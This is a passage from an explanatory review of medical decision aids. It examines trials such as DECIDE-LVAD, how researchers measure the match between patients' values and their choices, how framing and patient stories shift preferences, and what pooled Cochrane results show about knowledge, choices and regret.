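Patients who used the aid gained 5.5 percentage points more knowledge during their education than those who didn't, but a month later the two groups knew about the same amount. Patients' reported choices matched their values much better with the aid, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.45). The aid did not improve the match between patients' values and the treatment they received.

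The differences in decisional conflict and regret could be due to chance. Allen and colleagues had predicted that the aid would not reduce conflict, since making frightened patients face a threat to their lives may unsettle them for a while. The regret scores come only from patients who were still alive and answered the survey. At six months, 27% of the control group and 41% of the aid group did not return it, most often because they had died, and the missing patients were concentrated among those without a pump. The scores might therefore leave out patients who declined the pump and regretted it before they died.

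### Calculating concordance

Sepucha and colleagues describe three steps in most calculations of concordance. Researchers ask patients what matters to them, record the option each patient chose, and work out how well the option serves those values. The third step leaves a lot of freedom, and an example with 100 imagined patients shows how much can depend on it. Suppose that 80 of them mainly want to live longer and 20 mainly want to avoid surgery, and that they would choose as follows with usual education or with an aid:

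| Main value | Choice | Usual education | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live longer | Pump | 74 | 60 |
| Live longer | No pump | 6 | 20 |
| Avoid surgery | Pump | 16 | 4 |
| Avoid surgery | No pump | 4 | 16 |

The simplest measure is the share of patients whose choice matches their values. That share was 78% with usual education (74 + 4) and 76% with the aid (60 + 16), so the aid seems to have lowered it slightly.

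Allen and colleagues used a correlation called Kendall's tau, which compares patients in pairs. A pair counts as concordant (*C*) if the patient who cares more about living longer chose the pump and the other patient did not. It counts as discordant (*D*) if they chose the other way round. A common version of tau divides the difference by an average of two numbers, the pairs who differ in their values (*V*) and the pairs who differ in their choices (*K*):

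τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*V* × *K*)

With usual education, there are 74 × 4 = 296 concordant pairs and 6 × 16 = 96 discordant pairs. *V* is 80 × 20 = 1,600 and *K* is 90 × 10 = 900, so tau is (296 − 96) / √(1,600 × 900) = 200 / 1,200, or 0.17. With the aid, there are 960 concordant pairs and 80 discordant pairs, and *K* is 2,304, so tau is (960 − 80) / √(1,600 × 2,304) = 880 / 1,920, or 0.46.

So tau nearly triples while the share of matching choices falls. With usual education, almost everyone takes the pump, and most choices match only because most patients want what the pump offers. With the aid, a patient's choice depends much more on their values. Twelve more of the patients who want to avoid surgery avoid it, but 14 more of those who want to live longer go without a pump. Which result is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and neither measure accounts for that.

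The imagined figures resemble the trial's, but the trial's rise in tau does not show what share of real patients made a choice that fit their values. A high percentage of matches can also occur without a strong link between values and choices. The near-perfect match in the prenatal trial that Wong and colleagues reviewed, for example, could arise if most women want the usual option and receive it by default.

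Tau also becomes unreliable when hardly anyone declines. At one month, all but about eight of the control patients who answered said they wanted the pump, so the figure of 0.17 depends heavily on those eight. *The Dutch Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator Decision Aid in Clinical Practice*, a stepped-wedge trial of an aid for another implanted device, which shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous, had an even more lopsided result, with only two patients declining. The researchers suggest that their aid may not have made it clear enough that declining can be medically reasonable.

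### Why fewer patients received a pump

The fall in pumps from 83% to 52% is one of the largest changes in treatment in any trial of a decision aid, but the aid may not have caused all of it. Hospitals started using the aid in random order, and by chance the hospital that implanted the fewest pumps used it for the longest time and the hospital that implanted the most used it for the shortest. After statistical adjustment for differences between hospitals and over time, the rates were 80% without the aid and 54% with it, and the rate fell at five of the six hospitals. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that such adjustments may not fully remove the problem.

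Patients in the aid group also tended to be less ill. On a standard scale of severity, 45% of them were in the four least severe classes, compared with 18% of the control group. Patients who are less ill can more easily put off an operation. The researchers adjusted for whether patients were in the hospital and how recently they had learned of their heart failure, which would capture only part of this difference.

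Many patients without a pump had not refused one. The medical team judged 24% of the aid group ineligible, compared with 8% of the control group, and this difference accounts for about half of the fall. At one month, 39% of the aid group did not say they wanted the pump, but only 8% said they had decided against it. The rest may have been undecided, or doctors may have turned them down. If the analysis counted such patients as choosing treatment without a pump, some of the measured concordance is based on choices that patients didn't make.

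Doctors' decisions about eligibility, which vary between hospitals, may also explain why concordance with the treatment received did not improve. George, Rawitscher and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone deserves a second chance*, found that 28 of the 237 patients who received a first pump at their center in Texas had been turned down elsewhere. A patient who wants a pump to live as long as possible can therefore count as a mismatch at a hospital that refuses it and a match at one that implants it.

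### Values that move

Concordance is a sensible standard only if patients choose based on values they already hold. In DECIDE-LVAD, patients reported both their values and their choice in the same survey, a month after they enrolled. By then some may already have had the operation. A patient who has just had major surgery has a reason to say that living longer is worth it, while one whom doctors have turned down has a reason to say the opposite. Comparing the choice with the values patients reported before their education would have been a better test, though it would have missed any change in values that came from learning what life with a pump is like.

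The aid does not seem to have changed patients' values much. The groups' average values already differed by 0.8 of a point before anyone used it, and by 1.0 a month later. But individual patients' values may have changed in opposite directions, which the averages would not show. Over six months, both groups also moved away from wanting to do everything possible. If a patient's values change after the operation, it is unclear which values the choice should have matched.

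Other trials provide stronger evidence that the way researchers ask about values can change the answer. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with men who were considering prostate screening. Men who chose repeatedly between imaginary screening tests became slightly less likely to name the chance of dying as the most important feature, while men who rated and ranked the features directly came to give that chance more importance. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to be screened. A researcher who scored the men's intentions against their stated values could have reached different conclusions depending on which exercise they had done.

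Shaffer and Hulsey (2009), in *Are patient decision aids effective?*, argue that values exercises may create preferences instead of discovering them. They also point out that a choice can be consistent with a mistaken value. People are poor at predicting how they would feel in a state of health they have never experienced. For example, patients on dialysis report a better quality of life than healthy people expect. A patient who declines a pump because they dread depending on a machine has made a choice that matches their values, but they might have adapted to the machine within a few months.

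This objection is serious, but concordance still has some use. Although a choice that fits a patient's stated values isn't always a good one, a choice that contradicts all of them is worth questioning.

### Who decides what a value implies

To calculate concordance, researchers must also decide which option each value supports. In DECIDE-LVAD this was easy, because both ends of the scale mentioned surgery and a machine. But the question was so close to asking whether patients wanted a pump that high concordance may mainly mean they answered two similar questions the same way. A question about more general values, such as independence or time with family, would avoid this problem, but researchers would then have to guess whether a pump helps or harms a particular patient's independence.

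The card exercise that Lewis and colleagues used for bowel screening shows how much such rules can matter. Every card counted equally, so a person who chose seven in favor of screening and two against appeared to lean towards it. But one of those two cards might have said that a colonoscopy would bother them, and that alone could be enough for them to decide against screening. Asking people whether they agreed with the result was a good safeguard, especially as the assistant encouraged anyone who disagreed to explain why.

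DECIDE-LVAD's single question could not capture such explanations. A man who scores 2 may decline the pump because his wife is too frail to care for him, or because he thinks he probably wouldn't survive the operation. A woman who scores 9 may accept it because her first grandchild is due in the spring. The scale would count both choices as mismatches, although both people have good reasons. If the man who doubts he would survive is wrong about the odds, his mismatch comes from a mistaken belief, which a question about values alone could not reveal.

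### Trials of values exercises

According to the Cochrane review, decision aids on average improve the match between patients' choices and their values, but the aids combine facts with exercises. Witteman and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the exercises by reviewing trials that compared support that included an explicit exercise, such as rating outcomes or discussing goals, with the same kind of support without one.

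People who did an exercise were 4 percentage points less likely to make a choice that conflicted with their stated values (95% confidence interval 2 to 6 points). This result comes from only 11 of the 43 trials, because the others did not report how many people made such choices. In 18 of the 43, people made imaginary decisions. The reviewers found no difference between real and imaginary decisions but still advise caution, partly because not every trial checked whether people understood the facts on which they based their values.

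The exercises that did best calculated which option fit a person's ratings. Bansback, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, describe the usual method. The user gives each feature a weight for its importance, and each option gets a score on each feature. The total for an option is then

total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

where *w* is the weight of a feature and *s* is the option's score on it. Bansback and colleagues' program listed the features in order of the user's weights and selected the option with the highest total in advance, though users could pick another.

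Such programs have an advantage on a test of concordance. If a program tells people which option fits their ratings, and researchers then check whether their choices fit those ratings, anyone who accepts the suggestion passes. Witteman and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A preselected option makes the problem worse, because people tend to leave defaults alone. Bansback and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that any layout influences the user, so it may as well direct attention to what the user cares about. That is reasonable if the weights are right, but if they are unstable, the program bases its recommendation on answers the user might soon change.

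The review also includes a trial of 894 women with heavy periods, which is better evidence on whether facts are enough. Information alone did not affect which treatments the women had. When the researchers added an interview about what mattered to each woman, fewer women had the more invasive treatment. The interview seems to have affected treatment either because it helped the women apply the facts or because they then spoke up more in the consultation.

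A newer review, *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (Van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026), is less positive about these exercises. It covered 50 studies of exercises that put numbers on people's preferences, and found limited and mixed evidence that they work. Eleven studies assessed concordance in some way, but only two asked people what they intended to choose both before and after the exercise, so the other nine can't show whether the exercise brought anyone's choice closer to their values.

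### Better matches without a greater sense of clarity

Another weakness of rating exercises is that people can rate everything as important. Yılmaz and colleagues tested an exercise that infers values from trade-offs. They asked 282 Dutch people with experience of other cancers to imagine that they had early lung cancer and could choose between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy, with about equal chances of survival. Everyone read the same information. One group did no exercise before choosing, another ranked six features of treatment, and the third compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments. In a pair, one treatment might have severe side effects and a high certainty of success, while the other had few side effects and less certainty. The program used each person's earlier answers to select treatments they would value nearly equally, and at the end showed which features had counted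 most.

The odds of a preference that fit the person's values were about 2.4 times as high after the trade-off exercise as after no exercise, and 1.9 times as high as after ranking. Yet people who did the trade-offs felt no clearer about their values. Their average clarity score was 81 out of 100, compared with 82 without an exercise and 85 after ranking. The exercise also shifted the average preference by more than a point on a ten-point scale, apparently towards surgery. (One sentence in the article gives the opposite direction, but the averages and the discussion both indicate surgery.)

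The gain in concordance may be partly an artifact. Yılmaz and colleagues had not planned to measure concordance and constructed the score after collecting the data. For the trade-off group, they used the feature that the program had inferred to be most important. For the others, they used the feature the person had ranked first, or second if survival came first. The groups therefore differed in how the researchers measured their values as well as in what they had been asked to do. In every pair shown to the trade-off group, the treatment on the left represented radiotherapy and the one on the right represented surgery, though neither was named. People in this group had in effect compared the two treatments 12 times before stating a preference, so that preference was likely to match the values inferred from their earlier choices.

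If the gain is real, people can choose more consistently with their values without noticing any difference. They can also feel surer of a choice that fits their values no better. In experiments on imaginary colon surgery that Witteman and colleagues include, listing pros and cons lowered decisional conflict but did not improve concordance between choices and values. A feeling of clarity is therefore a poor check on whether a choice fits, and may come just from having read some information. Yılmaz and colleagues suspect that this happened in their trial, where even people who did no values clarification exercise felt very clear.

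The sense of clarity still matters for endorsement, because a person who understands why an option suits them can defend it, or notice when the reason no longer applies. Someone who has a better match but doesn't understand why has to trust that the option suits them. The trade-off exercise made people who were less comfortable with numbers feel clearer about their values, but it made those who were more comfortable feel less clear.

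Researchers could ask people whether they endorse the inferred values, as Lewis and colleagues did with their cards. Yılmaz and colleagues showed participants which features had counted most but not which treatment those features favored, because they worried that naming the treatment might steer the decision too much. Participants therefore had no opportunity to say that the program had drawn the wrong conclusion.

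## Cancer drugs and prostate tests: the same facts presented differently

The trade-off exercise for lung cancer changed people's preferences even though everyone had read the same information. The wording of a statistic, the order of the pages or a patient's story might do the same. A trial that compares a decision aid with usual care can't separate these effects from the effect of the facts themselves, because the aid group receives the facts in only one form. To do that, researchers have to give different people the same facts in different forms.

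### Survival and mortality

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read how many patients would live and others read how many would die. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, give the figures:

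| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| *Survival version* | | |
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |
| *Mortality version* | | |
| Dead after treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Dead by one year | 32 | 23 |
| Dead by five years | 66 | 78 |

Either choice can be reasonable. More patients are alive after five years with surgery, but more are alive after one year with radiation, which someone who cares most about the coming months might prefer. There seems to be no reason to prefer radiation only when the figures describe deaths. Yet 44% of the 336 people who read the mortality version preferred radiation, compared with 18% of the 247 who read the survival version. The difference was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

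Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. In their theory, people judge outcomes by their distance from a starting point, and a given difference feels larger near that point than far from it. Ten deaths are close to none, whereas 90 and 100 survivors are both far from none. The result is still a little odd, because people usually avoid risks when they read statistics as gains, which would have made surgery, the option with the immediate risk, less popular in the survival version.

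Surgery was also more attractive when the researchers named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chances of being alive at each date. But these changes affected the information as well as its presentation. The word "surgery" reminds people of things they already know, and an average life expectancy doesn't show the risk of dying during the operation.

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that restating survival figures as mortality changes the information people take from them, because many might misread the mortality version. When they repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, 81% preferred surgery after reading the survival version and 20% after reading the mortality version. Several students complained that the deaths came to more than 100. They had added the figures, although the 32 deaths by one year include the ten during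 treatment. Added this way, the deaths total 108 for surgery (10 + 32 + 66) and 101 for radiation (0 + 23 + 78), so radiation looks safer in the long run when it is actually worse. Readers are unlikely to make this mistake with the survival figures, since it makes no sense to add this year's survivors to last year's.

Macchi and Zulato then tested another 180 students, giving some of them a reworded mortality version in which ten patients die during surgery, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. The gap almost vanished, with 73% preferring surgery after reading the survival version and 71% after reading the reworded mortality version. In a third experiment, 52% of those who read the original mortality figures thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those who read either of two clearer versions. Of the people who chose radiation after reading the original figures,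 45% said they chose it for its long-term results.

So at least some of the famous effect probably came from false beliefs, which clearer writing can correct. The new experiments don't rule out other effects of wording, because only 45 students read each rewritten version and a real difference of as much as 20 points could have gone unnoticed. Macchi and Zulato also cite two earlier studies that listed the deaths separately for each period, only one of which found an effect of wording.

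### Risks first or benefits first

The people in these experiments were imagining an illness. In *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010) studied 663 women facing a real decision. All were at high risk of breast cancer and could consider taking tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent it but has side effects. The women used an online decision aid whose design the researchers randomly varied.

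*Decision Aid Design Decisions Had Significant Impact on Patients' Knowledge, Risk Perceptions* (Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues, 2006), an earlier conference report on the trial, lists five features that varied, including whether the risks came before or after the benefits. The factorial design let the researchers separate the effect of order from those of the other features.

Women thought more favorably of tamoxifen if they read about its risks first, apparently because what they read last had more influence. Those who read about the risks last also worried more about side effects and thought they were more common.

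The order made no difference to women who were also told their chances of getting other serious diseases, such as colon cancer. Perhaps these figures gave them a fixed standard, so that they no longer judged each number against the one before. The extra information also made women less interested in finding out more about tamoxifen. This could be a new bias, or it could be a reasonable response to learning that breast cancer is only one of several risks they face. If it was reasonable, the shorter version had left out something relevant.

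Two other design choices raise similar problems. Some women saw the statistics as pictographs, grids of small figures with some shaded to show how many people an outcome affects. These women thought that breast cancer and the side effects were both more common, and were less likely to say they would take the drug. Other women saw the total risk of each side effect instead of the additional risk from tamoxifen. Suppose three in 100 women would develop an eye problem without the drug and four in 100 with it. A designer can accurately write "four in 100" or "one more in 100". The total figures caused more worry, perhaps because some readers blamed the drug for problems that would have occurred anyway.

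### Other patients' stories

Many aids include short accounts by patients who have had each treatment. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, tested how far such stories can override statistics. They asked people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia and travelers at Detroit's airport to imagine having angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The choice was between bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty, a less invasive way to open a blocked artery. Everyone read the cure rates and some patients' stories. For some readers, the proportion of stories with a happy ending matched the cure rates, and for others it didn't. The share who chose bypass was:

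| | Stories matched the cure rates | Stories didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Cure rates in prose | 41% | 20% |
| Cure rates in a pictograph, with a quiz | 38% | 44% |

When participants read the rates in prose, an unrepresentative set of stories halved the number who chose bypass. When they also received a pictograph and a quiz about the rates, the stories had no significant influence. A second study tested the pictograph and the quiz separately. The quiz made no difference (27% chose bypass with it and 28% without), but the pictograph raised the share choosing bypass from 27% to 40%.

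Stories may affect people's choices even when they match the statistics, perhaps because one vivid failure influences people more than several successes. In an earlier study by Ubel, described in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, people who had read no stories were the most likely to choose bypass (58%).

The review *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?* found that stories in written aids tended to draw readers towards the storyteller's choice. It also reported that a table summarizing the facts did not prevent this in a study of kidney dialysis. This suggests that a picture can counter a story's influence in a way that a table can't.

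More recent experiments cast doubt on whether pictures are enough. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (2024), Line, Jaramillo and colleagues told people about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections relieved chronic headaches in 87.3% of 1,000 patients. Some then read about Jamie, a patient whose headaches persisted. The statistic already counts Jamie among the failures and she had no side effects, so her story should not change anyone's estimate. Yet negative stories like hers consistently affected whether people thought a treatment worked, would try it or would give it to a child. The effect persisted when people had decision aids with pictures of the statistics.

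A story can sometimes give people information that a statistic lacks. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* also covers a vaccination study in which stories made people think bad reactions were less likely but more severe. Readers may well learn from a patient's story how bad a complication is, just as viewers of the dementia video may have learned what the disease looks like. Jamie's story is useful because it rules out this explanation.

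### What moved the users of a PSA aid

Nobody has to intend a bias for the order of an aid to matter. The users whom Scalia and colleagues studied turned sharply against the PSA test, with the share who wanted it falling from 74% to 29%. All 164 of them read the same ten questions and answers in the same order:

| Question | What users read |
|---|---|
| 1. What the test involves | It is a blood test |
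| 2. Lifetime chance of prostate cancer | 15% |
| 3. Meaning of a high PSA level | 30% of these men have cancer, but infection and inflammation can also raise the level |
| 4. Meaning of a normal level | 15% of these men have cancer |
| 5. Effect on the chance of dying | 0.6% of men who don't have the test die of prostate cancer |
| 6. Advantages | A third of prostate cancers are aggressive, and a small number of men benefit from early treatment |
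| 7. Risks | The test can't identify an aggressive cancer, so a high level leads to further tests such as biopsies |
| 8–10. Further harms | Risks and side effects of biopsies, and risks of treatment |

The number who wanted the test began to fall at the third question, rose slightly at the sixth and was lowest at the tenth. A regression linked the first, third and seventh questions to the change of preference. Scalia and colleagues suggest that information about risk may be the "active ingredient".

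The regression can't show what a man would have chosen without reading a particular question. It used his preference at each question to predict whether he would end up switching, so it identifies the questions where his answer helped predict his final one. The first question illustrates the problem, because learning that the PSA test is a blood test is unlikely to have put many men off, and most still wanted it at that point.

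The order of the questions is a further difficulty, because the advantages came sixth and the last four questions were all about harms. If men respond as the women considering tamoxifen did, that order alone would make the test less appealing. Scalia and colleagues say that randomizing the order would have strengthened their findings. The wording of the third and fourth answers could matter too. Saying that seven in ten men with a high level do not have cancer makes the test sound unreliable, but the same figures imply that a man with a high level is twice as likely to have cancer as a man with a normal one, which makes it sound useful.

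The knowledge test doesn't help explain the shift either. Men who learned more were no more likely to change their preference, but 68% had all five answers right before they began, so the test could not measure any learning in most of them.

These men had searched for advice on whether to have a test, so they were probably in some doubt already. All of them named a preference at the start, but only a third felt sure of the best choice, and preferences people are unsure about are easy to change. The researchers couldn't tell whether users were patients or health professionals, and 34 users were under 45.

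The study also had no control group. Scalia and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which an online aid called Prosdex lowered intentions to have the test by 18% relative to no aid, far less than the fall among their own users. Prosdex was a different aid with different users, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure bias.

The researchers also did not learn who went on to have the test. Even the randomized evidence on that is poor. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a meta-analysis, rated the risk of bias from missing data as high in seven of the 13 trials that recorded whether men had been screened.

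### Two aids for early prostate cancer

*Head to head randomized trial of two decision aids for prostate cancer* (Fagerlin, Holmes-Rovner and colleagues, 2021) compared two existing booklets for men choosing a treatment. Researchers randomly assigned 1,028 men having a prostate biopsy at four American veterans' hospitals to receive one of them, then followed those found to have early cancer. The main choices were surgery, radiation and watchful waiting, which means treating the cancer only if it causes symptoms. Life expectancy is almost the same with each, but the side effects differ.

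The simple booklet used plain language, gave risks as numbers of people out of 100, included patients' stories and encouraged men to take part in the decision. The complex one was harder to read, gave risks as percentages and laid out the options as decision trees. Some of the researchers had helped develop the simple booklet.

Before seeing the urologist, 285 of the men with early cancer said which treatments they might have if the biopsy found cancer. Those with the simple booklet were more likely to be considering watchful waiting, and the groups also differed in their interest in external radiation. Both groups got about half the answers right on a knowledge test. Six months later, hospital records showed no significant difference in treatment, with 46% of one group and 52% of the other on watchful waiting.

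When the researchers asked the men again about a week after the consultation, the two groups no longer differed in their preferences, so doctors had not simply overruled men who still wanted different things. Recordings of the consultations help explain why the difference disappeared. Treatment depended mostly on what the urologist recommended, and urologists based their recommendations on age and the grade of the cancer. They often asked what the patient wanted but rarely used the answer. In more than a third of consultations, they did not mention monitoring the cancer as an option.

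The early preferences may also have been fragile because the men stated them before they knew they had cancer, and because they could say yes to as many treatments as they liked. A man who would consider watchful waiting for a hypothetical cancer may feel differently once he is diagnosed.

The booklets differed in content as well as presentation. The simple one had patients' stories, while the complex one had a good deal about advanced cancer, which was irrelevant to these men and could have made their own disease seem more dangerous. The trial shows that the choice of aid can affect preferences for a while, but not whether plain language, the stories or the material on advanced cancer was responsible.

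### A test for the influence of presentation

A stricter trial would have three groups. One would receive usual care, and the other two would receive different versions of a decision aid, both accurate and containing the same facts. Suppose that 70% want a screening test after usual care, 50% after version A and 60% after version B. Compared with usual care, version A lowered demand by 20 percentage points and version B by 10. The facts alone can't explain the 10-point difference between A and B. A researcher who had tested only version A might have attributed the entire 20-point drop to the facts.

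The facts may not have caused the 10 points that A and B have in common, because the two versions might also share a way of presenting them, for example by ending with the harms. Getting the same preference from two versions is reassuring only if they differ in the ways that are likely to matter, such as wording, order and pictures.

Researchers would also need to check what people believed afterwards. If readers of the two versions estimate the risks differently, as the Milan students apparently did, at least one version is misleading and needs rewriting. If their estimates are the same but their preferences still differ, the presentation must have affected their preferences in some other way, perhaps by making one outcome seem worse or more prominent.

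None of the large decision aid trials described so far compared different presentations of the same facts. The Australian trial of breast screening booklets came close, but its 13-point drop in intentions is the effect of presenting the facts about overdiagnosis in one particular way. If a third group had received the same facts in a booklet designed by the trial's critics, the trial could have shown how much of the drop depended on the layout.

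The way facts are presented can affect preferences about as much as the facts themselves. Switching from survival to mortality figures changed preferences by 26 points and unrepresentative stories changed them by 21, compared with 19 points for the survival figure in the Denver study of CPR. But this comparison probably exaggerates the role of presentation in practice, because the two presentation experiments used imaginary illnesses and a few sentences of text, in versions chosen to differ as much as possible. A patient who reads a long booklet and then talks to a doctor sees the same facts presented in several ways.

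The 26 points are also only a net shift, and the gross shift could be larger. In the experiment by McNeil and colleagues, suppose that *x* people in every 100 would choose radiation after either version. Then 18 − *x* would choose it only after the survival version and 44 − *x* only after the mortality version, so the number whose choice depends on the wording is

(18 − *x*) + (44 − *x*) = 62 − 2*x*

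Since *x* can range from 0 to 18, between 26 and 62 people in 100 would choose differently depending on which version they read. The other 38 to 74 would make the same choice either way, so the wording is no reason to doubt their preference.

Researchers could identify people whose choice depends on the presentation by showing everyone both versions. Tversky and Kahneman hold that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person would, on reflection, see them as the same problem. Someone who prefers surgery after seeing one table and radiation after seeing the other could compare the two, see that the numbers agree, and then decide.

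## Pooled results, and whether people endorse their changed preferences

Trials of single decisions have had very different results. Facts about overdiagnosis made women less interested in breast screening in Australia but not in Spain, and aids about joint replacement were associated with less surgery in some studies and more in others. Reviewers can combine trials to reduce the influence of chance, but an average over many decisions may not describe any one of them well. The average also can't show whether people who changed their minds think they were right to do so.

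### Knowledge, risks and values across 209 trials

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, the Cochrane review, compares aids with usual care. Its main results, with 95% confidence intervals, are:

| Outcome | With a decision aid | Trials | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (out of 100) | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | 25,492 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | 7,796 |
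| Informed choice that matches values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | 9,377 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | 4,348 |
| Feeling uninformed (out of 100) | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | 58 | 12,104 |
| Feeling unclear about values (out of 100) | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 | 11,880 |
| Decision regret (out of 100) | 1.23 points lower (3.05 lower to 0.59 higher) | 22 | 3,707 |

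The reviewers rate the evidence that decision aids increase knowledge as high-certainty, and trials published since 2015 point the same way as older ones. The result for people's risk estimates matters more for preferences, because a fact has to change a person's estimate of the chances before it can reverse their choice.

The reviewers are only moderately confident that aids help people choose in line with their values, because only a small set of the trials reported this outcome, according to Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*. The ratio of 1.75 is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many people make an informed choice without an aid. The ratio was about 46 in the Spanish mammography trial, where only one woman in the control group, which received a leaflet, made an informed choice, and 1.19 in the Italian trial,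 where more than a third of the control group did. The outcome also requires people to be informed, so it can improve merely because they know more, as it did in Australia.

In 161 of the 209 trials, the reports did not make clear whether participants or staff knew who had received the aid. This hardly matters for a knowledge test, but it could affect ratings of how people feel. People who have just worked through a program designed to inform them may say they feel informed partly because they think they ought to.

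### How much the choices changed

The estimated effect of decision aids on surgery has shrunk as reviewers have included more trials. In the 2014 edition of the Cochrane review, people who used an aid were 21% less likely to choose major elective surgery. In the 2017 edition they were 14% less likely, and the confidence interval just reached no effect. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) then pooled 42 trials and found almost no difference. Among people with an aid, 46.7% chose the more invasive option, compared with 47.9% of people without one (risk ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.04).

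The three figures aren't strictly comparable. Cheng and colleagues included decisions where both options are operations, such as the choice between mastectomy and lumpectomy. When a trial didn't report which treatment patients received, they counted the stated preference as the choice. Usual care may also have improved, leaving less for an aid to add. Even so, the expectation that informed patients generally choose less surgery looks weaker than it did ten years ago.

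The overall average combines decisions that may go in different directions:

| Decision | Trials | Risk ratio for the more invasive option |
|---|---|---|
| Operation on the lower spine | 2 | 0.70 (0.49 to 1.01) |
| Permanent heart pump | 2 | 0.77 (0.51 to 1.15) |
| Prostate cancer surgery | 3 | 0.91 (0.65 to 1.26) |
| Breast reconstruction | 3 | 0.99 (0.83 to 1.18) |
| Cesarean section | 4 | 0.99 (0.87 to 1.14) |
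| Joint replacement | 6 | 1.01 (0.89 to 1.15) |
| Preventive removal of breasts or ovaries, and hysterectomy | 5 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.24) |
| Breast cancer surgery | 8 | 1.13 (0.88 to 1.46) |

Chance could explain why people given information seemed less keen on back operations and keener on preventive surgery. Cheng and colleagues write in their abstract that choices varied with the type of surgery, but their test for this variation gave a *P* value of 0.08. They rate the certainty of the overall result as very low.

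Outside surgery, the 2017 Cochrane edition found that people given a decision aid were 12% less likely to choose a PSA test and 65% more likely to start a new diabetes drug, though the second figure comes from only 447 people. For most other tests it found no difference. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, which pooled 19 trials with 12,781 men, concluded that aids may not affect whether men actually have the PSA test. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, gives an odds ratio of 0.87 for attending screening with an aid. The confidence interval (0.67 to 1.13) includes a moderate effect in either direction.

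So people learn a lot from decision aids but, on average, choose much as they would have anyway. Many people's corrected estimates probably stay on the same side of their break-even chance, and switches in opposite directions cancel out in the average. In the trials that Cheng and colleagues pooled, people who had just used an aid scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on knowledge than people without one. One to six months later, the gap was a tenth of a standard deviation and could have been due to chance, although only four trials tested people that late.

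Satisfaction doesn't clearly improve either. *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 trials with cancer patients. Knowledge rose by 0.91 standard deviations and decisional conflict fell slightly, but satisfaction with the decision hardly changed (0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.48). Chen and colleagues conclude that aids do not effectively increase satisfaction, but the confidence interval is so wide that it would be safer to call the effect unknown.

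### Feeling certain without hearing of the alternative

A study from Singapore shows why an average score for how people feel about a decision can mislead. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, Ozdemir, Choong and colleagues (2026) studied 75 patients aged 70 or over with failing kidneys. Such patients can have dialysis, in which a machine or a fluid in the abdomen cleans the blood, or conservative management, which treats their symptoms without dialysis. For patients aged 75 or over, dialysis extends life very little on average and means more time in the hospital. Yet the hospitals' standard materials mainly compared types of dialysis and did not mention conservative management.

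Counselors gave 52 patients a standard session and guided 23 others through a web-based aid that set out both options, estimated the patient's survival with each, and included a values exercise. Decisional conflict fell from 56.6 to 9.9 with standard counseling and from 43.5 to 9.4 with the aid. After adjustment, the aid made patients no more certain than standard counseling did, but it reduced conflict slightly more among family caregivers.

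The aid appeared to give patients no benefit on this outcome, but awareness of conservative management rose more among patients who used it, and fewer of them started dialysis within six months. After adjustment, their odds of starting were about a fifth of the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.99). The dialysis result is fragile because the difference before adjustment could have been due to chance and the study was not randomized. Ozdemir and colleagues enrolled everyone in the standard group first and began enrolling the aid group more than a year later, so other changes at the hospitals could be responsible.

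Patients in the standard group ended with scores well inside the range in which people tend to act on a decision, even though their counseling materials left out a reasonable alternative to dialysis. Some were presumably certain because they thought they were only choosing a type of dialysis, which is an easier decision.

### What equal regret can mean

If aids led people into choices that they later rejected, we would expect aid users to report more regret. The Cochrane review found no difference in regret, and the estimate is fairly precise. Moving one answer on the regret scale by one step changes the total by 5 points. The confidence interval, from 3.05 points lower to 0.59 points higher, rules out an average effect of that size.

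However, an aid can affect regret about the choice itself only among people who chose differently because of it. If an aid leaves everyone else's regret alone, then

average difference = share who chose differently × change in their regret

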